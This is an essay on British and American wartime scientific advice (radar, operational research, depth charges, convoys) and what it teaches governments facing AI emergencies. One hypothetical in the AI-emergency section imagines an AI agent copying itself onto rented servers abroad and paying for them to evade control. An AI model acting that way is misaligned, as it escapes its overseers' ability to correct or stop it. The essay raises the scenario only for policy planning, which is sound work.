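# Lessons from wartime scientific advisers for advising governments during AI crises

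## What does a scientific adviser do in an emergency, and how can influence be judged?

Scientific advice in an emergency is technical judgement that scientists and engineers give to political or military leaders who must act before the facts are settled. Britain and the United States developed much of the modern practice between 1934 and the 1970s, when scientists advised on air defence, submarine warfare, bombing and nuclear weapons, often with only days or weeks to reach a view. Leaders acted quickly on some of this advice, but they also missed some good advice and followed some bad advice. Both governments now need technical advice on artificial intelligence (AI), especially on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. How much they can learn from the earlier experience depends on what the advisers did and how their influence can be judged.

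### Advising and deciding

An adviser supplies technical judgement but has no power to decide. A hydrologist can estimate how likely a river is to rise above a flood wall. An official must weigh the risks and costs of moving 40,000 people out of their homes, knowing that some may come to harm on the way, and answer for the decision. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) makes this distinction for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises British ministers during a crisis. Advisers help ministers make sense of the evidence, so that decisions are "informed rather than dictated" by it. Ministers then weigh the advice against other advice and their own experience, and no single source should settle the matter.

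In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel (1974), two American physicists who studied their government's science advisers, thought it impossible to separate advice cleanly from policymaking. Officials never have adequate information about something like the safety of a new drug, and waiting for more is itself a decision. Only a person who knows the technical material can judge how much the gaps matter, so advisers end up helping to make policy. Officials know this and tend to pick advisers whose politics resemble their own.

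Leaders can also push decisions onto scientists. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers said they were "following the science". The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, published in December 2020, concluded that ministers had looked to scientists for judgements only politicians could make, and that this helped delay the first lockdown.

Primack and von Hippel argued that outside advisers are useful even to governments with their own technical staff. Senior officials rarely lack information, but it reaches them through several subordinates, each of whom can delete things and few of whom can add anything useful. The same subordinates also draw up the options. An outsider whose career does not depend on how the advice is received can criticise both the information and the options.

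A leader who turns to a scientific adviser usually cannot check the adviser's work. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson has not carried out the expert's inquiry, may be unable to do so, cannot assess the evidence it produced and may not even understand that evidence. The layperson can at most have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layperson is still relying on experts.

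Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He argued that a novice who has to choose between two rival experts, and has no time to become one, can still look at how each rival answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what credentials and professional ratings the rivals hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He also warned against simply counting how many people agree, because if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word.

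A deadline limits how much a minister can learn from each item on Goldman's list. A minister with six months can stage a debate between the rivals, pay for a second study and wait to see whose early predictions come true, but one with two days has to rely on reputations, credentials and whoever is already in the building. Secrecy makes matters worse because few outsiders are allowed to see the material, and those few have often trained and worked together. C. P. Snow, a chemist and novelist who recruited scientists for the British government during the Second World War, had this situation in mind when he lectured at Harvard in 1960 on what he called "cardinal choices". *Science and Government* (Jardine, 2012) quotes his description of a handful of men making such choices in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what the choices depend on.

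### Three tests of advice

When people call an adviser influential, or complain that a government ignored its scientists, they may be judging whether the advice arrived before the decision was due, whether it led the leader to act differently than he or she would have without it, or whether it was right. Advice can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others, as an invented case shows.

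A town of 40,000 people lies behind a flood wall 5.0 metres high. Moving everyone out by bus, at a steady rate, takes 24 hours. The river will peak at noon on Sunday, so the official in charge must decide by noon on Saturday. She is cautious and will order everyone out unless she hears something that changes her mind. The river will in fact reach 5.6 metres and flow over the wall. The table shows three things her adviser might do.

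| Forecast | When it arrives | What the official does | In time? | Changed the decision? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 metres, safe to stay | Friday noon | Distrusts it and orders the evacuation at noon on Saturday | Yes | No | No |
| 4.4 metres, safe to stay | Saturday, 6 pm | Calls off the evacuation she ordered at noon | No | Yes | No |
| 5.6 metres, everyone must leave | Sunday, 9 am | Carries on with the evacuation she ordered at noon on Saturday | No | No | Yes |

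Each version passes exactly one test. The second is the disaster, because after six hours the buses have moved 10,000 people, and 30,000 are still in the town when the water comes. Late advice can still do harm, but it can also do some good. If the official had meant to keep everyone at home, a correct forecast at 6 pm on Saturday would have left her 18 hours, enough to move 30,000 people but not the last 10,000. To pass all three tests, the adviser would have had to bring the correct forecast by Saturday noon to an official who would otherwise have made the wrong decision.

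Timing is the easiest of the three to establish afterwards because letters and minutes are dated. But it is not always a fair measure of advisers, who may have had no control over when they were consulted. The Institute for Government found that in 2020 ministers consulted SAGE about the return of university students too late for it to give useful advice.

Influence is much harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened without the advice. In the third version of the flood, the forecast matched the decision perfectly but had no effect on it. The same problem arises in real cases. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* (2021) compared SAGE's minutes and papers, along with evidence to parliamentary committees, with what the government did before the first lockdown, and found high consistency between advice and policy. It interprets this as ministers relying on their advisers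 to define the problem and find feasible solutions. But it also describes advisers who kept their standing by following the "rules of the game", and the record would also be consistent if advisers trimmed their advice to what ministers would accept. A written plan that a leader dropped after hearing the advice is stronger evidence of influence.

Officials also use advice for purposes other than learning from it. Primack and von Hippel noted that they use it to delay a decision, back up an official under attack, or justify a change of policy. Evans and Matthews (2024) accordingly distinguish substantive from symbolic advice in their study of the US president's current science council. An adviser with an office near the president and a busy diary may be supplying mostly symbolic advice.

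The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, an essay on the agency's formal forecasts for policymakers, says that a great many of their judgements cannot be checked, and that a senior reader tends to judge the whole output by two or three that made an impression. Forecasts given as probabilities are also hard to check. If the hydrologist had put the chance of a flood at 30 per cent, the outcome on one Sunday would not show whether the figure was right. In war, the decision itself often removes the evidence, because nobody can observe the campaign that the commanders chose not to fight. Since a careful adviser can be unlucky, it is worth judging separately whether later evidence bore out an old estimate and whether it was reasonable on the records available at the time.

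### Five questions to ask of each case

The tests show what happened to a piece of advice, but explaining why requires looking at the arrangements around the adviser. The same five questions about those arrangements apply to a committee on air defence in 1934 and to a government AI laboratory in 2026. The answers differ from case to case, and a "yes" is not always a good sign.

1. Did the adviser have direct access? Direct access is the right to put advice to the decision-maker in person, without passing through intermediate offices. It avoids the filtering that worried Primack and von Hippel. It may also avoid the colleague who would have spotted the mistake. Snow used the term "court politics" for attempts to exert power through a man who already holds a concentration of it, a definition that The Washington Times (2013) quotes.

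2. Did the adviser have data access? This means seeing the raw records on which a judgement rests, and not a summary by an interested party. The hydrologist with the river gauge readings is in a different position from one with a reassuring letter from the company that owns the dam upstream.

3. Was there a sponsor with power to act? A sponsor is a commander, minister or official who has that power, wants the advice and protects those who give it. One would like to know what happened to the advice when the sponsor lost office, and whether the adviser could tell the sponsor something unwelcome.

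4. Could anyone test the advice quickly against results? Goldman observes that a layperson may be able to check some of an expert's statements later, even if not when the expert makes them. Anyone can read a flood gauge on Sunday. A change in tactics that crews try every week produces results every week, while advice about a weapon that nobody has built produces none.

5. Was there an independent check? That is a second group, not answerable to the first, that can test an estimate before anyone acts on it. Snow thought it dangerous to have one scientist alone among non-scientists, "whoever he is". A check takes time, though, and a second group that borrows the first group's data and assumptions may be no better than Goldman's guru with his followers.

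Even if the cases gave consistent answers, the evidence would be only suggestive. The cases are few, historians know them because they were dramatic, and much of the testimony comes from people who took part or took sides. Snow's account casts the chemist Henry Tizard as the hero and the physicist Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, as the villain. Jardine sides with Snow but acknowledges that people still argue over whether Tizard or Lindemann was right.

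### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event caused or driven by AI systems that forces a government to decide within hours, days or weeks. How to license AI companies is also a hard technical question, but it is not an emergency, because a parliament can spend a year on it and hear every side.

Other papers define an emergency differently. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on how the US government might respond, is close to the definition used here in its focus on "time-sensitive" threats, but it covers only national security. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) instead defines a catastrophe by its severity, as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. That definition suits a law or a disaster plan, but it suits the study of advice less well, because nobody knows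 the eventual toll in the first hours and estimating it is part of the adviser's job.

The same work names two routes to catastrophe, and a hypothetical example illustrates each. The first route is misuse. In the example, hospital computers fail in six cities on a Tuesday, and investigators suspect that criminals are using a newly released AI model to find the weaknesses they exploit. The government could order the developer to cut off access to the model, but hospital engineers are using the same model to repair the damage. The minister has until Wednesday night to decide.

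The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control (Gruetzemacher, 2026). A cloud-computing firm discovers that an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries and is paying the bills. The developer says the copies are harmless leftovers from a test. Shutting down the data centres would stop payments and phone services for millions of people, but if the developer is wrong, waiting gives the agent more time to spread.

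In both examples, the people who understand the system best work for the company with the most to lose. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reported that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". A minister who relies on those companies' experts faces an acute form of Hardwig's problem, as well as Goldman's question about interests and bias. American researchers have begun to rehearse such decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times with players acting as the senior committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security.

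A definition based on deadlines could leave out the most important advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) argues that loss of control would probably come on gradually before it came on suddenly. If so, the advice that mattered most might be a warning given months earlier, when no one had to decide anything. Similarly, in wartime air defence, the useful work began five years before the bombers came.

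### Chronology, 1934 to 2026

- 1934: Henry Tizard becomes head of a committee on Britain's air defence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960).
- 1935: a trial near Daventry shows that radio waves can detect an aircraft.
- 1940: the young physicist R. V. Jones tells Winston Churchill that German bombers are navigating by radio beams.
- 1941: the physicist Patrick Blackett sets out how scientists should work inside military headquarters.
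- 1941: the Butt Report measures how far British bombs are falling from their targets.
- 1942: Lord Cherwell's dehousing paper estimates how many Germans bombing could make homeless.
- 1943: British advisers disagree over whether Germany has a long-range rocket.
- 1945: scientists on the American atomic bomb project give conflicting advice about using it against Japan.
- 1949: the General Advisory Committee (GAC) of the US Atomic Energy Commission opposes a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.
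- 1954: President Eisenhower turns to James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a study of surprise attack.
- 1957: after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, Eisenhower creates the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).
- 1958: Western and Soviet-bloc experts meet in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests.
- 1960: a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, JASON, begins studying defence problems for the US government.
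- 1973: President Nixon dissolves PSAC after his science adviser resigns, as Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* recounts.
- 2009: Britain uses SAGE for the first time, during the swine flu outbreak, by the Institute for Government's account.
- 2023: Britain and the United States announce institutes to test AI models, the forerunners of today's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI.
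- 2026: dangerous AI models appear, and the White House needs technical advice on them.

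## How did a small committee get radar into Britain's air defences before the war?

In 1934 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had no dependable way of knowing that bombers were coming. A government subcommittee had reported in 1928 that listening for engines was the only method that might work, and it stopped work that November, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Engineers were building large reflectors that could pick up the sound of an aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres away, which Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* equates to about four minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 500 kilometres an hour. The bomber would fly another 15 kilometres while the sound travelled to the reflector.

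### From a death ray to a test flight

A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the Air Ministry, looked for research on air defence and found very little. He warned his director, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless science found a new way to help. Within five months, Wimperis had started the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

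Most people called it the Tizard Committee, after its chairman, then head of Imperial College in London. Wimperis and Rowe served on it with the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Snow (1960), in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, said that Tizard insisted on Hill and Blackett, partly because both had military experience and could talk easily to officers. A minister told the Commons that a small committee would make the most rapid progress (Hansard, 1935). The committee had no laboratory or money of its own, but Tizard also sat on a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main defence planning body, so he could put the scientists' case to ministers himself.

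Reports from Germany described a weapon that used powerful radio waves. Shortly before the committee first met on 28 January 1935, Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station at Slough, to assess "the practicability of proposals of the type colloquially called 'death-ray'" (quoted in the Royal Society's *Tracking radar*, 2019). Watson-Watt passed the problem to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins.

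To disable a pilot, the ray would have to warm his body by about 2°C. Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, estimated that this would take about 5 gigawatts with a simple aerial. More elaborate aerials could have cut this to hundreds of kilowatts by focusing the beam, but no country could generate even that much power at wavelengths of a few metres. Wilkins reported that the ray was impractical and suggested that radio might detect aircraft instead. Purbeck Radar recounts that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing radio reception, so aircraft evidently reflected some of the radio energy. The committee told Rowe to get figures.

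Wilkins treated a bomber's metal wings, about 25 metres across, as an accidental aerial. Such an aerial responds strongly to waves twice its own length, so he chose a wavelength of 50 metres. He imagined the bomber 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away along the ground, which makes the direct distance √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 kilometres. Austin reconstructs the rest of the sum, for each ampere of current in the transmitting aerial, as follows:

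1. The transmitter produces a field of about 14 millivolts per metre at the aircraft.
2. That field drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings.
3. The wings send out waves of their own, which reach the receiver with a strength of about 15 microvolts per metre.

Short-wave broadcasting transmitters of the time used about 15 amperes, which raises the last figure to about 230 microvolts per metre. Watson-Watt allowed generously for losses and told the ministry to expect about 100, which ordinary receivers could detect. He worried that he and Wilkins might have got "a factor of ten wrong", but thought even such an error would not be fatal.

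His draft memorandum, sent on 12 February, also described how a working system might locate an aircraft. A transmitter would send short pulses, and the delay before each echo would give the distance. Three such distances would fix the aircraft's position on a map, as Radar Pages explains.

Wimperis asked for £10,000 to investigate. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the request went to Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of the ministry's research, who was interested but wanted a simple practical demonstration first. On 26 February, two weeks after Watson-Watt sent the draft, a Heyford bomber flew a set course near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. Watson-Watt's team waited in a van a few kilometres away. They had adjusted their receiver to cancel the direct signal from the transmitter, so that only waves bouncing off the aircraft would move the trace on the screen.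 They detected the bomber at an estimated range of eight miles, according to *1935*, a short history from UKSSDC, a British solar data centre.

This proved that a metal aircraft reflects enough ordinary radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect. It proved little else, because the watchers knew the bomber's route in advance and the equipment could not measure the distance or direction of an aircraft whose position they did not know. But the rest of the scheme depended on detecting that reflection, and Dowding had learned at little expense that it could be done.

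### Stations and minutes

The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year. On 13 May a small team arrived at Orfordness, a disused airfield on the Suffolk coast, and by the end of July it could detect known aircraft up to 39 miles away. The team needed taller masts to detect aircraft further away, so the ministry acquired Bawdsey Manor, a country house on cliffs to the south, as a research station and the headquarters for a chain of stations around the coast. Five were ready by 1938, according to the Air Ministry's history, and Austin counts 20 in April 1939.

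In Snow's account, Tizard's committee chose radar long before anyone had decisive evidence. Its members reasoned that they had nothing to gain by waiting, because either radar would work, in which case officers should start learning to use it at once, or Britain had no defence at all. Snow admired the decision but called it lucky.

The range mattered because fighters needed time to take off and climb before the bombers arrived. Suppose, in round numbers, that bombers approach at 240 miles an hour, or 4 miles a minute. Fighters climbing at 2,000 feet a minute take 8 minutes to reach 16,000 feet. Reporting the raid, choosing a squadron and getting it off the ground takes another 4 minutes. In those 12 minutes the bombers fly 48 miles.

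| Detection range | Warning before bombers reach the coast | Where the bombers are when the fighters reach 16,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 22 miles (sound reflector) | 5½ minutes | 26 miles inland |
| 39 miles (radar in July 1935) | 9¾ minutes | 9 miles inland |
| 78 miles (twice that range) | 19½ minutes | 30 miles out to sea |

The calculation makes the sound reflector look better than it was, because it ignores the time sound takes to arrive. It also ignores the time fighters need to fly from their airfield to the raid. Even so, it shows that slow work on the ground could waste much of the extra warning radar gave. If reporting and take-off took 8 minutes instead of 4, the bombers in the last row would be only 14 miles from the coast when the fighters were ready.

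### Learning to use the warnings

Tizard began working on this problem before the chain existed. On 13 July 1936 he asked Christopher Courtney, the deputy chief of the Air Staff, to approve trials of how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if they knew roughly where it was when it was ten minutes from the coast. The trials began at Biggin Hill airfield in Kent on 5 August. Campbell's account of them in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* draws on official correspondence. She is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged the trials, and wants him to have some of the credit that usually goes to Dowding.

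The officers at Biggin Hill had no radar. In the early trials, bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point while navigators on the ground calculated where the fighters should go to meet them. The fighters succeeded on 26 of 28 runs. Then the bomber crews began turning when they liked, and the navigators had to keep calculating new courses, sometimes too late. With practice they improved, and by April 1937 they could bring fighters to within three miles of a bomber that was changing its height, speed and course in 17 of 20 trials. Three miles might be close enough on a clear day, but it was little use in the dark, and Campbell describes a reluctance to try interceptions at night.

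A scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked with the RAF officers, and their superiors mostly left them alone. They found out what equipment an operations room needed and how to use it. The Air Ministry's official history of the RAF's scientists credits them with developing the technique that won the Battle of Britain. The dates support part of that large claim, because the RAF had spent about two years learning how to use aircraft positions by the time the radar stations could supply them regularly, in 1938.

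The radar stations measured distance well but direction badly, so two of them could report the same aircraft in different places. At Bawdsey, a small team under E. C. Williams developed the filter room, where staff reconciled the conflicting plots before passing a single track to the people directing the fighters. The team found that the best basic method was range-cutting, which uses the distances from two stations and ignores the bearings.

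Suppose two stations stand 30 miles apart on a straight coast and report the same aircraft at 50 and 40 miles. If the staff draw a circle around each station with the reported distance as its radius, the circles cross at only one point out at sea, 40 miles straight out from the nearer station. If they had relied instead on a bearing from the farther station that was wrong by ten degrees, they would have put the aircraft almost 9 miles from its true position.

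Williams's team sent up test flights and redrew the tracks on paper to work out each station's errors. They also found that RAF observers with six months' practice, at two or three hours a day, were better than the scientists at watching the screens. In November 1938 the filter room moved from Bawdsey to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, north-west of London. Rowe seems to have coined the term "operational research" for this kind of work, which later spread to other RAF headquarters.

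Dowding, who had asked for proof that radar was possible, had taken over Fighter Command in July 1936 and now had to make it useful. He was keen but touchy. He complained to Douglas that he had been told too little about the Biggin Hill trials, and in December 1937 he objected that he had come across a programme of further trials only by chance.

### The quarrel of 1936

Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist, had also wanted scientists to work on air defence. Letters in the Churchill Archives Centre show that in January 1935 he was helping Churchill and another senior politician, Austen Chamberlain, to press the prime minister for a committee on night bombers. He had a low opinion of the Air Ministry's committee. In a letter of 22 January, he told Churchill that Tizard was a good man, but that he and Wimperis both took salaries from the ministry and the other two members had never had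 anything to do with aeroplanes. Lindemann wanted a committee with instructions to find new methods and the power to run experiments.

Lindemann joined Tizard's committee in July 1935. Snow said Churchill had made this a condition of accepting a seat on the Committee of Imperial Defence's air defence subcommittee, along with the right to keep criticising the government in public. Churchill's condition may not fully explain the appointment, since a minister had told the Commons in February that Lindemann already had an invitation.

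Lindemann wanted infra-red detection and aerial mines, small explosives that would hang in the path of bombers, to have priority over radar, according to the International Churchill Society. When he could not persuade his colleagues, he went to Churchill, who could raise his objections with ministers. Tizard protested in a letter archived as *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*. He wrote that Churchill had attacked the committee's work without asking for Tizard's views, and had then made "other wild criticisms" at a meeting. Tizard did not mind Lindemann discussing the work with Churchill if it led to fresh ideas, but he thought it had so far only slowed things down. Churchill also heard from Watson-Watt, whose letter about his radar work is in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Official* file for 1936.

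The quarrel came to a head in July 1936. Lindemann abused Tizard so savagely at one meeting that the secretaries had to leave the room, according to Snow, quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz. Blackett and Hill wrote to express their disquiet and resigned in August. On 3 September Lord Swinton, the air minister, wrote that he had received three resignations and had to dissolve the committee, according to the catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *Correspondence with Philip Swinton (Lord Swinton)*. The ministry then re-formed it without Lindemann. Hansard (1937) lists the radio physicist Edward Appleton as a member by February 1937.

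None of this stopped the trials at Biggin Hill, which had been going for four weeks when Swinton dissolved the committee. That same day, Tizard was writing a memorandum about how errors in the fighters' courses grew with time. Officers and engineers were now doing most of the work, so the trials could continue for a few weeks without a committee.

Lindemann had a better case than Snow allowed. He was right to press for urgency, since Rowe had found the same neglect from inside the ministry. He was also right to worry about night bombers. Watson-Watt predicted in February 1936 that if radar succeeded in fair weather, an enemy would turn to attacking at night or through cloud. By Campbell's account, radar sets for fighters became effective only in 1941, after months of German night raids. It was reasonable to want other ideas explored too. But Churchill could not judge whether infra-red or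 mines deserved priority, and taking the argument to him produced no evidence about which would work.

Snow went further in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), arguing that if Churchill had become air minister at the time, Lindemann would have headed the committee and the radar project would have stopped. That claim can't be tested. Douglas also thought that Lindemann never really believed in radar, yet the Churchill Archives Centre records that Lindemann was still sending Churchill papers on it in 1938, along with others on mines and balloons. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* reports that when critics attacked Snow's treatment of Tizard and Lindemann, he fell back on his warning against relying on a single scientist. Tizard and Lindemann clashed again over bombing in 1942.

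### The committee on air offence

In January 1937 the Air Ministry set up a Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Offence, also chaired by Tizard, to do the same for bombing. It helped improve the bomb-sight, and some of its ideas proved useful later in the war, but it did little to prepare Bomber Command for war in 1939. In May of that year, the commander of one bomber group reported that crews flying above cloud by day could expect to get only within about 50 miles of a target. Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the official history of the bombing campaign, explain why the committee achieved so little.

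Tizard raised the problem of navigation at the start of the committee's work, and in May 1937 he suggested that radio signals from the ground might guide the bombers. In November 1938 he complained to a senior officer that "no one seems very anxious to get our advice". The committee discussed using radar for navigation in July 1939, but Watson-Watt, who was there, thought he could not speed up such research without delaying other vital work.

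Webster and Frankland attribute much of this to the committee's lack of a direct connection with Bomber Command. The crews' difficulties reached the scientists through the Air Ministry, and seemed less clear and urgent by the time they arrived. RAF officers came to the meetings but were not members, because the ministry did not want to be bound by the committee's recommendations. There was also no unit where scientists and crews could try out ideas together, as there was at Biggin Hill.

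In June 1938 the head of Bomber Command, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, asked for a unit of six modern bombers, with crews, to test equipment and tactics. The Air Ministry agreed after he asked again, but it could not find the 25 square miles it needed for a bombing range, because civilian authorities objected to every site. The unit did not start until 1940. Lindemann had said in 1935 that an advisory committee needed the power to carry out experiments, and the committee on air offence suffered badly because it lacked that power.

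### What the comparison can prove

The two committees had the same chairman and served the same ministry, but they faced different kinds of problem. The air defence committee's problem was well defined, and anyone at Biggin Hill could see whether the fighters had met the bomber. It also had early trials and a commander who wanted the results. Bombing involved several problems at once, including navigation, finding the target, aiming and fighting off enemy aircraft, and peacetime training hid how badly crews would do. In 1938, only about one in eleven of Bomber Command's flying hours was at night.

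But these differences occurred together, so comparing the two committees cannot show which mattered most. Bombing was also harder to study in peacetime, because crews could not rehearse long flights over enemy territory. The air offence committee also began two years later, and its membership may have been different. According to the Air Ministry's history, it had the same members as the air defence committee, but Webster and Frankland give a different list, which does not include Blackett until 1939.

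The two committees also competed for the same experts. Watson-Watt had little time to work on the bombers in 1939, so success in air defence probably slowed the work on air offence. The comparison also can't show that Britain would have had no radar without Tizard, since Snow mentioned that several countries had started similar secret experiments. The stronger case for the committee is that it got radar started quickly and had the RAF practising before the stations were ready.

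### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Air defence | Air offence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Yes. Tizard sat on a subcommittee with ministers and took the plan for trials to the Air Staff in person. | Only in part. The committee had no direct link with Bomber Command. |
| Data access? | Yes. Scientists took part in the trials and recorded the tracks themselves. | Poor. The crews' problems reached the committee through the Air Ministry. |
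| A sponsor with power to act? | Yes. Dowding could pay for the work and later put it to use, and Swinton re-formed the committee. | Weak. Ludlow-Hewitt wanted trials but could not get a unit to run them. |
| Quick tests against results? | Yes. Dowding had his demonstration within two weeks, and each run at Biggin Hill gave a result. | Few. The trial unit did not start until 1940. |
| An independent check? | Only in part. Dowding insisted on a demonstration, but no separate group compared radar with its rivals. | None that Webster and Frankland describe. |

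Lindemann was a member of the air defence committee and had rival schemes to promote, so he was not an independent check on it. After he left, it had no comparable critic. The lack of a critic did less harm than it might have, because the scientists and the RAF could test radar cheaply at each stage and would soon have found out if it did not work.

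## How did scientists inside military headquarters change what commanders did?

When war began in September 1939, some of the scientists who had worked on radar at Bawdsey moved into Fighter Command's headquarters. Coastal Command and Bomber Command took in similar teams in 1941, and other RAF headquarters followed. These teams, called operational research sections, scientifically analysed the records of military operations to improve later ones. By March 1945 about 200 scientific officers were doing this work for the RAF, according to the Air Ministry's history.

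Patrick Blackett, formerly of the Tizard Committee, became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941. The command's aircraft protected convoys and hunted U-boats, the German submarines that sank almost 2.2 million tons of shipping that year. In September he spoke to senior staff at the Admiralty, which ran the navy. His notes for the talk, *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), led the Admiralty to make him its chief adviser on operational research in December. They also helped inspire the US Navy to set up its own operational research group.

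### Blackett's case for working at headquarters

Blackett thought scientists had to work in or near the operations room because the records were there. These included signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather reports. Secrecy generally kept such records from the research establishments that designed the equipment, and the officers best able to analyse them already had important posts and no time for detailed study.

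A section would begin with the records of one kind of operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats. It would try to account for the results in numbers, using what it knew about the weapons and the conditions, and then ask whether different tactics would do better. Blackett thought that collecting the figures was enormously valuable in itself, because staffs often did not know what their own forces were achieving. Scientists could also arrange some operations to settle a doubtful point. They could explain crews' needs to engineers and tell officers what could be built.

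He wanted the section to be an integral part of the command. Harold Larnder, who later led Coastal Command's section, wrote in 1943 that such sections were "solely responsible" to their commanders-in-chief. A central office at the Air Ministry could circulate the sections' reports, with permission, but could not give them orders.

Blackett used an invented case to show why officers needed help with figures. In it, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. The question is whether these results show that B is better.

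Suppose crews used the two weapons equally often and under the same conditions. If the weapons are equally good, each of the six successes is as likely to belong to one as to the other. There are 64 ways to divide six successes between them, and B gets at least four in 22 of them, or 34 per cent. If A is actually 50 per cent better, each success has a 40 per cent chance of being B's, and B still gets at least four of the six about 18 per cent of the time. A commander who abandoned A on this evidence could easily be giving up the better weapon. With 60 successes instead of six, the chance of B getting at least 40 if A were 50 per cent better would be less than one in 10,000.

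The assumption that crews used both weapons equally often matters just as much. If they had used B twice as often as A, equally good weapons would be expected to produce two successes for A and four for B. Blackett hoped such reasoning would help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

### Depth charges

Aircraft attacked U-boats mainly with depth charges, which explode underwater after a set delay or at a set depth. E. J. Williams, a physicist in Coastal Command's section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941. Crews had definitely sunk about 1 per cent of the U-boats they attacked, probably sunk another 2.5 per cent, and damaged 15 per cent.

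Most of the depth charges exploded 100 to 150 feet down. McCue, reviewing Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, explains that a U-boat had been out of sight for an average of 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived, and the setting reflected how deep it could go in that time. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018) gives the dive rate as two feet a second, or 100 feet in 50 seconds.

Williams realised that it was a mistake to aim at the average U-boat. Fifty seconds after diving, a U-boat moving at 6 knots, about 10 feet a second, could be 500 feet away in a direction the attacking crew did not know, and a depth charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet. But in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Crews knew where these U-boats were, yet their charges exploded at 100 feet, much too deep to sink them. Williams recommended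 setting charges to explode at a shallower depth, dropping them in a tighter pattern, and concentrating on U-boats at or near the surface.

The command took longer to change the setting to 25 feet than Naval Gazing says. By the Air Ministry's account, no available fuse could set off a charge shallower than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. Naval Gazing reports that the kill rate rose sevenfold with the change. The section also pressed for a stronger explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat rose with the cube of the lethal radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would raise it by nearly three-quarters (1.2³ = 1.73). But the Admiralty controlled the supply of explosives and gave other weapons priority, so the stronger explosive did not reach Coastal Command until April 1942.

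Air attacks on U-boats were still producing disappointing results at the end of 1942. The air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the scientists wanted more small ones. Photographs of attacks showed that poor aim was a more urgent problem. Crews thought their errors were about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side, and the air staff accepted their estimates. The photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line and about half that to the side. The charges also tended to fall too far ahead of the U-boat, because crews had learned to allow for its forward movement and allowed too much.

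The section then calculated that crews should drop their depth charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, which would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 per cent. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943.

By 1944, about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were succeeding, compared with 2 or 3 per cent in 1941. The section claimed a share of the credit, along with naval officers at the headquarters who knew submarine warfare well. The case for the shallow setting is very strong because it rests on simple geometry, but nobody can say how much of the rise the setting produced, since better explosives, aiming and training were introduced over the same three years. The idea was not wholly new, as a paper of December 1939 had made much the same point, and the air staff already knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets. Williams added a count of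 how many of these chances crews were wasting.

### The size of convoys

At the Admiralty, Blackett's group compared losses in convoys of different sizes. McCue reports that large and small convoys lost almost the same number of ships, so each ship was safer in a large one. This finding contradicted naval doctrine. Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross to America.

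American figures show the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), analyzes 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in the convoy | Average number of escorts | Average number of ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
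| 30 to 49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50 to 69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

At these rates, a ship had about a 4.5 per cent chance of being sunk on the crossing in a convoy of 20, compared with about 1.7 per cent in a convoy of 60. The chapter gives two reasons. A torpedo could pass through only three or four columns of ships, so extra columns did not give a U-boat more to hit. U-boats also found large convoys only slightly more easily than small ones, and sailing in larger convoys meant there were fewer convoys to find.

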